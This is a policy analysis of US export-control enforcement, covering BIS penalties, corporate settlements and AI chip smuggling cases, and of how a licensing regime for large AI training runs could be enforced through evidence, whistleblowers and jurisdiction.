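Whether a sale needs a licence depends as much on the buyer as on the country. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy, and suppliers may need a licence to sell them even ordinary goods. The controls also apply to American goods after they leave the United States. *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Edwards, 2026) describes how the German engineering company Exyte paid $1.5 million because its Shanghai subsidiary had arranged for flowmeters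 and similar parts, already in China, to go to the chipmaker SMIC, which is on the list.

Breaking a licence condition is a violation too. Teledyne FLIR, which makes thermal cameras, paid $1 million in February 2026, partly because an affiliate had not kept the records of product demonstrations that its licence required. Regulators could similarly penalise a developer for not keeping training logs that its compute licence required.

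The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. A developer that rented 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each would pay about $300 million in rent if they sat idle for 62 days. A compute regulator would therefore have to decide faster or accept applications long before the lease starts.

Officials conduct end-use checks, visiting buyers and asking to see the goods, to find out whether they went where the exporter said. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. Only 54 took place before the goods were shipped, so officials mostly discover diversion afterwards. Under a compute limit, a check would come too late if the training run had already finished.

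### Maximum penalties and denial orders

ECRA punishes a wilful violation with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. "Wilful" generally means that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful. Congress removed that requirement from the cash-structuring offence after *Ratzlaf*.

BIS does not normally have to prove knowledge or fault to impose a civil penalty. The statute sets the maximum at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The $300,000 figure rises with inflation and reached $374,474 in 2025.

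A company may fear a denial order more than either fine. The order bars the named person or company from taking part in exports of US-controlled goods, and anyone who knowingly supplies that party in breach of the order also commits a violation. In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS issued 29 such orders after criminal convictions. It can also issue temporary orders before any trial, and it renewed several against Russian airlines that had flown US-controlled aircraft into Russia without permission.

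A compute regulator could use the same kind of order to cut off a developer suspected of an unlicensed run from cloud companies and chip dealers, even if the developer had never held a licence that the regulator could withdraw. The order would have no effect on a developer that already owned its chips and generated its own electricity.

### What reduces a fine

BIS publishes guidelines for settling civil cases. Officials first decide whether a case is egregious, considering whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, whether managers knew of the violation, how much it undermined the purpose of the controls, and how large and experienced the company is. They then choose a starting figure for the penalty.

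| Type of case | Company disclosed the violation itself | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to half the value of the transaction | Up to the full value |
| Egregious | Up to half the statutory maximum | Up to the statutory maximum |

Officials then adjust the figure for the company's cooperation, repairs to its compliance programme, and whether BIS would probably have granted a licence if asked. Since 2024, deliberately failing to disclose a significant violation has counted against a company.

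The discounts can be very large. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker that reported itself, paid $500,000 for sending $17.1 million worth of silicon wafers to an affiliate of SMIC, about 3 per cent of their value. Exyte also disclosed its violations and paid $1.5 million, when the maximum penalty was over $5 million.

BIS may also suspend part of a penalty, so the company owes that part only if it breaks the settlement. Integra Technologies agreed to pay $3.3 million over parts that reached Russia, and BIS suspended $1.5 million of it. BIS gave M&M Wireless a three-year denial order for undervaluing exports and failing to keep records, but suspended the whole order on condition that the company complete compliance training. Suspension would suit a developer with little cash that had metered its runs badly. It would be a mistake for a forbidden run, because the developer would already have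 the model.

### Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials

Three of the largest recent settlements involve companies with compliance departments, lawyers and substantial lawful business. An AI laboratory would probably behave more like these companies than like smugglers.

Seagate sold more than 7 million hard disk drives to the Chinese company Huawei between August 2020 and September 2021. BIS had extended its controls to foreign products made with certain American technology, and Seagate's two main competitors had stopped selling to Huawei. Seagate continued because it judged that the rule did not cover its drives. In April 2023, it agreed to pay a $300 million penalty in instalments over five years. The penalty was 27 per cent of the value of the sales and about a seventh of the statutory maximum, but BIS estimated that it was more than twice the profit.

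Cadence, a Californian company that makes chip-design software, sold $45.3 million of its tools and services to China's National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2021 (Bacic, 2025, *American Leader in Semiconductor Design Agrees To Pay $140M*). The university was on the Entity List. Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary knowingly transferred the technology (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). This was the only one of the three cases to produce a criminal conviction. Cadence pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received three years' probation.

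Published figures for what Cadence paid differ because the criminal and civil penalties overlap. BIS imposed $95 million. Verdict, a business news site, put the criminal penalties at nearly $118 million, including $45 million in forfeitures, which implies a fine of about $73 million. Together, the civil and criminal penalties come to about $213 million, well above the total in the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. The totals fit if the government credited the criminal fine against the BIS penalty, leaving $95 million plus the $45 million forfeiture. However, BIS's annual report lists a criminal fine of $78.5 million, which doesn't match the $73 million implied by Verdict's figures.

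Cadence got only a 20 per cent discount because it did not cooperate fully, according to GRC Report's *Cadence to Pay Over $140 Million & Plead Guilty*.

Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories, learned in September 2020 that it needed a licence to sell certain equipment to SMIC. Kharon, a research company, reported from the settlement that Applied feared waiting for a licence could cost it $1 billion a year in business. It shipped partly built machines to its South Korean subsidiary, finished them there and sent them on to China. Its trade staff had concluded that a machine "substantially transformed" abroad was no longer American, but that concept comes from customs law and is not in BIS's regulations.

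In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million to settle export violations involving SMIC. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) counts 56 shipments worth about $126 million, so the fine was the statutory maximum of twice the value. Edwards gives 54 shipments worth $118 million, apparently counting only those from South Korea. In its announcement (Applied Materials, 2026), the company called the episode a "misunderstanding" of the rules, but it admitted the conduct in the settlement, according to Supply Chain Dive. Dibble's *Export Enforcement Update* reports that the settlement included a three-year denial of export privileges. BIS normally suspends such orders when it settles with a large exporter, and an active one would have closed much of the company's business.

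| Company | Illegal trade | Penalties | Penalties as a share of the trade | Other terms | Time from last violation to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% | Three audits; five-year denial order, suspended | 19 months |
| Cadence | $45 million | Over $140 million | About 310% | Three years' probation | About 4 years |
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252.5 million | 200% | Two internal audits; three-year denial order | 3 years 7 months |

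Prosecutors do not appear to have charged any individual in the three cases. At Applied Materials, the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments had left by the time of the settlement. Charging people at Seagate or Applied Materials would have been difficult, because an executive who believed the company's legal theory did not act wilfully. At Cadence, the employees who knew about the buyer worked for the Chinese subsidiary.

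An AI laboratory could behave as Applied Materials did. Its lawyers might conclude that some late stage of training was not "training" under the statute, and it might go ahead without asking the regulator. If the company sincerely held that view, a statute modelled on ECRA would allow only a civil penalty. A recklessness standard, together with a duty to ask the regulator in doubtful cases, would let prosecutors argue that the executives saw the risk and chose not to check.

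The Applied Materials case also shows that transaction value can be a poor measure of what a company stands to gain. The fine was twice the value of the shipments but a quarter of the yearly business the company feared losing. Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer interviewed by Kharon, thought BIS imposed the maximum fine partly because it believes big companies take little notice of small penalties.

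### The chip smugglers

The people accused of smuggling AI chips mostly worked through small companies, and prosecutors have treated them very differently from Seagate and Applied Materials. The government charged 17 defendants in six investigations between President Trump's return to office and November 2026, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

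The first convictions came from an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global, in Texas, in 2014 and left it inactive for ten years. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that in October 2024 he began buying H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina, working from a vacant office suite with a fake address. He flew out to inspect one batch, described it in the shipping papers as "Computer Servers" and sent it through Singapore to Hong Kong.

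Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, he and others exported or tried to export chips worth at least $160 million. Prosecutors estimated that only about $50 million worth reached China. At $35,000 each, that would be about 1,400 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in three weeks.

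Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence. A signed acknowledgement is easy to collect and is evidence that a buyer knew the rule, so a compute law could require every large buyer of chips or cloud time to sign a statement of the training limit.

Hao Global itself faces a fine of up to twice its gain, but the US attorney in Houston called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" (Dennis 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). The fine may therefore be uncollectable, which is the problem Shavell described, and deterrence would then have to come mostly from the threat of prison.

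Prosecutors charged two other men in the same operation. They allege that Fanyue Gong had workers in American warehouses replace Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company, Sandkyan. An undercover agent watched the workers in New Jersey in May 2025, and agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million the next day. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese technology company, allegedly helped recruit inspectors for the mislabelled chips and told them not to mention China.

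In the Florida case, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a Tampa estate agency that had apparently never sold a house, was a front for sending 400 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of 50 H200s and one of ten supercomputers containing H100s. One of the four defendants is Brian Raymond, an Alabama dealer accused of supplying chips, according to *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia). An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so the 400 chips would need almost eight months to reach 10^24 FLOP.

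The largest case involves servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. In March 2026, prosecutors indicted Wally Liaw, its co-founder and a board member; Steven Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Willy Sun, a broker. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

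Prosecutors allege that the group tried to fool inspectors by filling a warehouse with thousands of non-working dummy servers and using a hair dryer to move the serial-number stickers onto them. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded the preparations. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm while answering a Commerce officer's questions. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in autumn 2026, according to The Indian Express (*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).

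Two further cases are at an early stage. In late September 2026, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, who owned a computer business near Los Angeles, with smuggling over $300 million worth of servers. In New York, three men are accused of trying to buy thousands of servers for China through fake customers in Thailand. The seller's compliance checks stopped one order for 750 servers, worth $170 million. The court file includes a conversation in which one partner told another to delete the lines about Chinese buyers from his draft sales pitch, but assured him that nobody could use their conversation as evidence.

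| Defendant | Main charge and maximum sentence | Plea | Sentence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | Smuggling; 10 years | Guilty | None reported | Sentencing was due in February 2026 |
| Yuan | ECRA conspiracy; 20 years | None reported | None | Charged in late 2025 |
| Gong | Smuggling conspiracy; 10 years | None reported | None | Charged in late 2025 |
| Ho, Li, Raymond and Chen (Florida) | Conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering; 20 years | None reported | None reported | Charged in November 2025 |
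| Sun (Super Micro) | ECRA conspiracy; 20 years | Guilty | Due September 2027 | Home detention; must testify if asked |
| Liaw (Super Micro) | As above | Not guilty | None | Due in court in May 2027 |
| Chang (Super Micro) | As above | None | None | Fugitive |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Smuggling and export-control conspiracy; 20 years | None reported | None | Arrested in March 2026 |
| Chinese national in California | Conspiracy to export AI chips; 20 years | Convicted | One year and one day | Sentenced in June 2026 |
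| Lui | ECRA conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering; 20 years | None reported | None | Arrested in October 2026 |

Prosecutors have obtained guilty pleas, but the remaining cases could still fail. A court has excluded key evidence in one of the chip prosecutions, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

### Twenty years on paper

The California sentence of a year and a day, reported in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026), is about one-twentieth of ECRA's maximum. The extra day benefits the defendant, because federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only if their sentence exceeds a year. Someone sentenced to a year and a day can leave after about ten months.

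Other exporters have also received sentences far below the maximum. BIS's annual report lists seven people sentenced in the 2025 fiscal year for offences that included an ECRA charge. None of their cases involved AI chips.

| Defendant | Goods or data | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Patsulya | Aircraft parts to Russia | 70 months |
| Goltsev | Parts for drones and missiles to Russia | 40 months |
| Yermolenko | Electronic test equipment to Russia | 30 months |
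| Besedin | Aircraft parts to Russia | 24 months |
| Senbol | US Air Force technical data to a foreigner | 15 months |
| Bogonikolos | Electronic test equipment to Russia | 15 months, already served |
| Bohmerwald | Accelerometers to Hong Kong | Two years' probation |

The median sentence is 24 months, a tenth of the 20-year maximum, and several of these defendants were also convicted of fraud or money laundering. The case closest to AI chips is Lin Chen's, which involved sending chip-making equipment to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Prosecutors charged him under an older emergency-powers statute that also has a 20-year maximum, and he received a four-month sentence and a $5,000 fine.

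Federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consider but need not follow, recommend roughly five to six and a half years in prison for a first offender who evades national-security export controls. A guilty plea usually reduces that to between four and five years. Judges have often imposed shorter sentences, perhaps because the defendants were middlemen, or because a shipment of electronics seems less dangerous to a judge than to a policy analyst.

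Judges might treat unlicensed training with similar leniency, particularly if the model had not hurt anyone. A legislature that copied the 20-year maximum in the Sanders–Casar bill should expect much shorter sentences unless it also directed the Sentencing Commission to set a guideline range for the new offence. Given Nagin's findings on long sentences, the difference between three years and ten may do little to deter an executive, and whether she expects any prison time at all matters more.

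Prosecutors added money-laundering charges in the Florida and Los Angeles cases. These charges carry a separate maximum of 20 years in prison and help investigators seize the proceeds. They apply only to the proceeds of crimes Congress has listed, so a compute statute would have to add unlicensed training to the list for prosecutors to use them.

### Staff, money and time

BIS reported $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, compared with $16 million in 2024. Most of that increase came from very few cases. The Cadence case accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. Without it, civil penalties would have been $13 million, not much more than the $10 million in 2024. Indictments rose from 112 to 162, which is better evidence of a broader effort, though many of BIS's criminal cases concern guns rather than chips.

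The agency is small for what it has to police. Its budget was $191 million in 2025, less than Applied Materials later paid in a single settlement. Congress then added $44 million, and the administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal year 2027, which Gerut reports would double the export-control workforce. Penalties normally go to the Treasury, so even a record year of fines does not fund more inspectors.

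A compute regulator with a licensing threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have far fewer applicants than BIS, because few companies can afford a training run that large. It could probably manage with a fraction of BIS's staff. But it would need engineers who could read training logs, and the companies it regulated could offer them much higher salaries.

It's hard to know how much smuggling BIS misses. American officials believe that China has obtained at least 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which cites a Bloomberg report. Dennis counted $974 million across four of the prosecutions. At $35,000 a chip, that is about 28,000 chips, or roughly a quarter of the officials' estimate. If all $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers went to China, the share would be closer to three-quarters. Both shares are rough, because some of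 the chips never arrived and newer ones cost more. They also measure how much smuggling has led to charges, and bringing charges is easier than punishing or preventing smuggling.

A training run on 115,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in 25 days. Even if prosecutors convicted everyone involved in the smuggling several years later, China would still have had enough chips to train a frontier model.

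David Rybicki, a defence lawyer, told Gerut that most investigations take years to develop. The alleged Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, and prosecutors brought charges two and a half years later. If the court keeps to its timetable, it will sentence Sun almost four years after the alleged scheme began. Hsu's case was unusually quick, and he pleaded guilty only a year after his first purchase.

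The Commerce Department began looking into the Singapore company Megaspeed in 2024, after the department's monitoring systems flagged a possible diversion of chips. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. BIS agents and Singaporean police then inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. Officials announced a criminal investigation in November 2026, without charging anyone. Nvidia's refusal to sell more did the most to protect the chips, and it came well over a year before the criminal investigation became public.

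Delay can also prevent a prosecution, because federal crimes must usually be charged within five years. A conspiracy charge can cover older conduct, since the five years start with the conspirators' last act, and Cadence's first sales were ten years old when it agreed to plead guilty. A developer that finished a training run in secret might go undetected for more than five years. The statute should set a longer limit, perhaps ten years, and make keeping the unlicensed model a continuing offence, so that the period does not start while the developer still has the model.

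### From shipments to training runs

Lui's case shows how much evidence a shipment can create. The indictment cites a purchase order for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, bank records, and a packing list showing the servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. A co-conspirator then allegedly emailed a Malaysian official to say that all 27 had gone on to China. The paperwork looked valid when the goods left the United States, but it recorded a false account that investigators could later compare with what actually happened.

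A training run creates no customs declaration, because nothing crosses a border. The main records are the developer's own logs, which the developer can delete. A training run also passes through no checkpoint like the Atlanta airport, where Commerce agents stopped 32 of Hsu's chips in February 2025. Signed quarterly statements of training runs could provide evidence similar to a customs declaration, because prosecutors could check them against electricity bills and chip records.

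The chips are easier to trace than the training, because somebody has to buy, house and power them, whatever their use. At Lui's price of about $35,000 a chip, $2.5 billion would buy around 71,000 H100s, which would need roughly 100 megawatts, including their servers and cooling. Officials argue that Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer of the Super Micro servers, a company in Bangkok, did not have 100 megawatts of data-centre space. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is not a red flag.

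The same comparison could expose an undeclared domestic cluster. A company that bought 71,000 chips and declared enough power for 10,000 would have to explain where the rest were. The regulator could make the comparison only if it received a record of every large sale, and export controls don't provide those records for chips that stay in the United States.

Smugglers also looked for exemptions in the rules. They sent servers through countries where no licence was necessary, and Commerce did not announce until November 2026 that it would require a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. If a compute law exempted universities, small companies or clusters below a certain size, some developers would rearrange their work to fit the exemption, so the regulator would need the power to close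 a gap in weeks.

Policy changes can also weaken the cases. Some of the chips Hsu smuggled were H200s, which the US government has since allowed Nvidia to sell to China. A judge may hesitate to impose a long sentence for evading a rule that the government later relaxed.

Counting boxes and reading serial numbers was not enough to detect the dummy servers in a warehouse of machines that were supposedly in storage. An inspector checking a compute declaration should therefore choose a random sample of servers, have them switched on and make each one complete a timed calculation that only a working chip could finish. A dummy would fail at once, as would a real server with its best chips removed.

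## Gathering proof and reaching defendants abroad

An inspection shows what a cluster can do on the day of the visit, but to convict anyone of unlicensed training, prosecutors must prove what its chips did months earlier and who knew about it. Some of the records and suspects may be in another country.

### From a power bill to a FLOP count

Suppose a country's limit is 10^25 FLOP and its regulator learns that a warehouse with no declared chips drew 14 megawatts around the clock for 60 days. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so that much power could run 10,000 of them. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would perform about 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 60 days, about twice the limit.

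The defence would dispute the assumptions behind the total, which would fall under the limit if the chips averaged less than 19 per cent of full speed. The company might also claim that the chips spent the two months answering customers' queries. Steady power use suggests training, because customer demand usually rises and falls with the time of day, but some other heavy computing jobs also draw steady power.

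If logs survive from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, they could settle the matter by showing whether a single job occupied most of the cluster. Investigators can also estimate the computation separately, using the finished model's size and the training log. If the model has 400 billion weights and the log records 9 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (9 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^25 operations. A defendant would struggle to explain why this estimate is so close to the one based on the electricity meter. The prosecution's expert must first check that the model uses all its weights on every token, because otherwise the rule would overstate the total.

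| Evidence | What it helps to prove | Who holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills and leases | Chip-days, dates, who paid | Cloud company, landlord, bank | Silent on what the chips computed |
| Power records | Scale and dates | Electricity company | Also fit other heavy computing |
| Scheduler logs | Which chips worked on one job | Developer or cloud company | Easy to edit or delete |
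| Chip logs | How hard each chip worked | Whoever runs the servers | Systems often overwrite them |
| Model files | Number of weights, stages of training | Developer | No reliable token count |
| Messages, budgets, licence forms | Knowledge | Company and staff | Spoken orders leave no trace |
| Testimony | Knowledge, and what the records mean | Staff | Witnesses may want leniency |

An expert can test a suspicious log by repeating part of the run. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, and restarting from one copy with the same data and settings should produce a model very close to the next copy. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed this kind of check in 2023. Repeating a thousandth of the warehouse run would take 600 chip-days, or six days on 100 H100s.

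### Keeping the records and seizing them

A company that has trained a model illegally has a strong incentive to delete its logs. American exporters must keep records of controlled shipments for five years, and a compute law could require developers to keep chip inventories, scheduler logs, token counts and written approvals for ten. Developers could also send the regulator a daily hash of their logs. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It reveals nothing about the contents, so trade secrets would be protected, but the regulator would notice if a company later replaced a log. Under US law, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is already punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

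Regulators need a legal right to enter the building. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in, though they do not need evidence of a specific violation to get one. The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it counted only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a car scrapyard. Drafters should therefore provide for fast inspection warrants and not assume that the exception will extend to data centres. To search the warehouse for evidence of a crime, investigators need an ordinary search warrant based on probable cause, which the power records and the missing declaration would probably establish.

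Once inside, investigators should leave the power on at first, because cutting it would wipe the chips' memory and might lock encrypted disks. Technicians should first make the running job save its state, then copy the disks, calculate a hash for each copy and record everyone who handles it (the chain of custody). Since 2017, federal evidence rules have let a qualified person certify such a copy in writing, usually without coming to court.

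If the developer rented its chips, the cloud company will have many of the records and may delete them within weeks, so investigators should send it a preservation request on the first day. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider must hand over data it controls even if it stores that data abroad. To get data from a foreign provider, investigators normally have to ask its government for help, which can take many months.

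### Secret evidence in an open trial

The first sign of a hidden training run may come from a spy satellite or an intercepted call. Intelligence agencies do not want to explain their methods in court, but defendants have a right to confront the evidence against them. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 (CIPA) sets out procedures for American judges to manage this conflict.

Before the trial, the judge reads the classified files privately and may let prosecutors give the defence a summary in place of the originals. A defendant who wants to reveal secrets in court must say so in advance, and the judge holds a closed hearing to decide whether they are relevant. If they are, the government can offer an unclassified substitute, provided the defendant can make substantially the same defence with it. For example, prosecutors might admit that a warehouse gave off heat consistent with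 14 megawatts of equipment instead of producing a satellite picture. If the judge rejects the substitute and the Attorney General still refuses to release the original, the judge can dismiss the charges.

The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) does not let a jury convict on evidence the defendant never sees. Investigators therefore do better to use intelligence as a lead and then collect bills and logs they can show to anyone. British investigators have little choice, because criminal courts there generally cannot hear what British agencies learned by intercepting calls or emails.

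Treaty inspectors could also turn a secret tip into usable evidence. MIRI proposes that member states pool intelligence and whistleblowers' reports, and allow challenge inspections within 24 hours when a credible concern arises. A jury could hear what the inspectors measured without learning what prompted the visit. However, chemical weapons inspectors have immunity from legal process, and a compute treaty that copied this immunity should explicitly allow inspectors to testify.

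### Protecting and paying insiders

Outsiders sometimes uncover an export violation by examining the product. Lawfare describes how the research firm TechInsights found that a Huawei AI chip appeared to come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC then reported itself to the American authorities, but millions of chips had already gone to China. Outsiders can't examine an unreleased model this way. Employees can also supply evidence that a company knew of a violation, which BIS reportedly wants before it will impose a fine.

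In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but the risks they feared were still legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the complaint to argue for a special law. A compute limit would solve part of the problem by itself, because an engineer who reported an unlicensed run would be reporting a crime.

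The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would go further by forbidding retaliation against current and former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal AI law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

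Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill might not cover outside evaluators whom companies hire to test their models, or employees who report violations of state AI law. The evaluators may be the first outsiders to notice that a model is far more capable than its declared training compute would suggest.

State protection for whistleblowers is uneven. California's SB 53 covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. That may exclude an engineer who only allocates chips, though the state's general law protects employees who report crimes. Illinois's whistleblower rules take effect in 2027. A Utah bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*,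 2026).

None of these laws pays informants. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would do so for export violations. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, announced in May that the Senate had passed the bill unanimously. A House committee had approved its own version in April, and in June the Senate bill was waiting in the House, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). An informant whose original information led to a qualifying case would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, according to Whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). On a fine the size of Applied Materials', that would be $25 million to $76 million.

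The model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whistleblower programme, which has offered the same percentages since 2011. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the Washington AI policy institute IAPS, credits the programme with helping to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. The SEC would have won some of that money anyway, so the figure overstates what the rewards achieved. Rewards also attract useless tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and more than half came from two people.

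A share of the fine is a poor reward for early warnings, the reports a compute regulator most wants. If a run will pass the limit on day 29, an engineer who reports it on day 20 may prevent the offence and leave no large fine to share, while one who waits until day 40 could become rich. The statute should instead provide a fixed payment for early warnings, from a fund that does not depend on the defendant's money. The payment would have to be substantial. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company.

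### Whose law applies

Courts accept that a country may punish what happens on its territory, but an engineer in California can start a training run in Malaysia for a company registered in Ireland. A statute should treat the offence as taking place wherever the chips are and wherever someone orders or controls the run. A US statute should also state expressly that it applies abroad, because the Supreme Court held in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) that a federal statute applies only within the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise.

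A state can also claim jurisdiction over its nationals abroad, as the CWC requires for individuals. This would stop an American researcher from escaping the limit by moving to a country without one. MIRI wants "do-not-assist" duties that would bar people and organisations, wherever they are, from funding, hosting, supervising or equipping banned research. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest, while people who exposed violations could receive asylum. An implementing law would have to extend both these duties and the draft's penalties to cover ordinary training runs as well as research.

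The United States makes a third, more contested claim to jurisdiction over foreigners abroad who use American technology. Its export rules already apply to chips and chip-making tools around the world. A compute law could similarly make it an offence to use controlled chips for an unlicensed run in any country. That would cover most large clusters today, because American companies design most of the chips, but it would encourage other governments to buy from non-American suppliers. It would also only give a court the right to hear the case, and authorities would still have to bring the defendant there.

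### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company can train on restricted chips by renting time on them abroad instead of importing them. Since October 2023, American rules have barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips are "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rules did not expressly mention renting, and data centres in Southeast Asia began to sell computing time on such chips to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

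A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries more than 12 million units of processing performance. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together, so a customer cannot avoid the rule by splitting its rental among them. The rule also applies if a data centre with chips already installed later starts serving such customers. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and those records could help prosecutors prove what an exporter knew.

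Twelve million units equal about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch figure repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent of full speed, that many chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 39 days but would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. The threshold would therefore be too high to enforce MIRI's limit of 10^24 and much lower than needed to enforce California's 10^26.

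BIS may not have the power to make this rule. It previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also lobbied for a statute, apparently because it believed it needed one. BIS now says the rentals have been illegal since 2023. A prosecutor would find it very hard to convict anyone for the earlier ones, since a data-centre manager who relied on the agency's published advice did not wilfully break the law.

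The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, the statute that BIS wanted, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled technology and penalise people who provide that access without one, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that the bill covers only uses of an item that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

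In mid-November, The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) listed the Remote Access Security Act among at least four chip bills that lawmakers were pressing Congress to pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were also trying to add chip controls to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on China's remote access to the most advanced chips. The Remote Access Security Act would control who may use the chips from abroad but would not cap the size of training runs. A compute law avoids this dispute if it defines the offence from the start to include training on rented chips.

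### Extradition and the double criminality rule

If a suspect is abroad, the prosecuting country usually asks the other government to arrest and surrender them under an extradition treaty. A court there checks that the conditions are met, and a minister normally makes the final decision. Most treaties require double criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries, though the names of the offences need not match. Many treaties also require that both countries could punish it with more than a year in prison.

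Unlicensed training fails the dual criminality test wherever it is legal. Suppose the United States adopted a limit of 10^25 FLOP, and an executive who had ordered a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in Texas moved to a country with no limit. That country's courts would have to refuse to extradite her because her conduct would not have been a crime there. They would also have to refuse if their country's limit were 10^26 FLOP. Two countries that both punish unlicensed training can therefore still fail to extradite suspects to each other because their limits differ. A country that implements a treaty only with administrative fines creates a similar obstacle, even though the OPCW accepts such fines as "penal" under the chemical weapons treaty.

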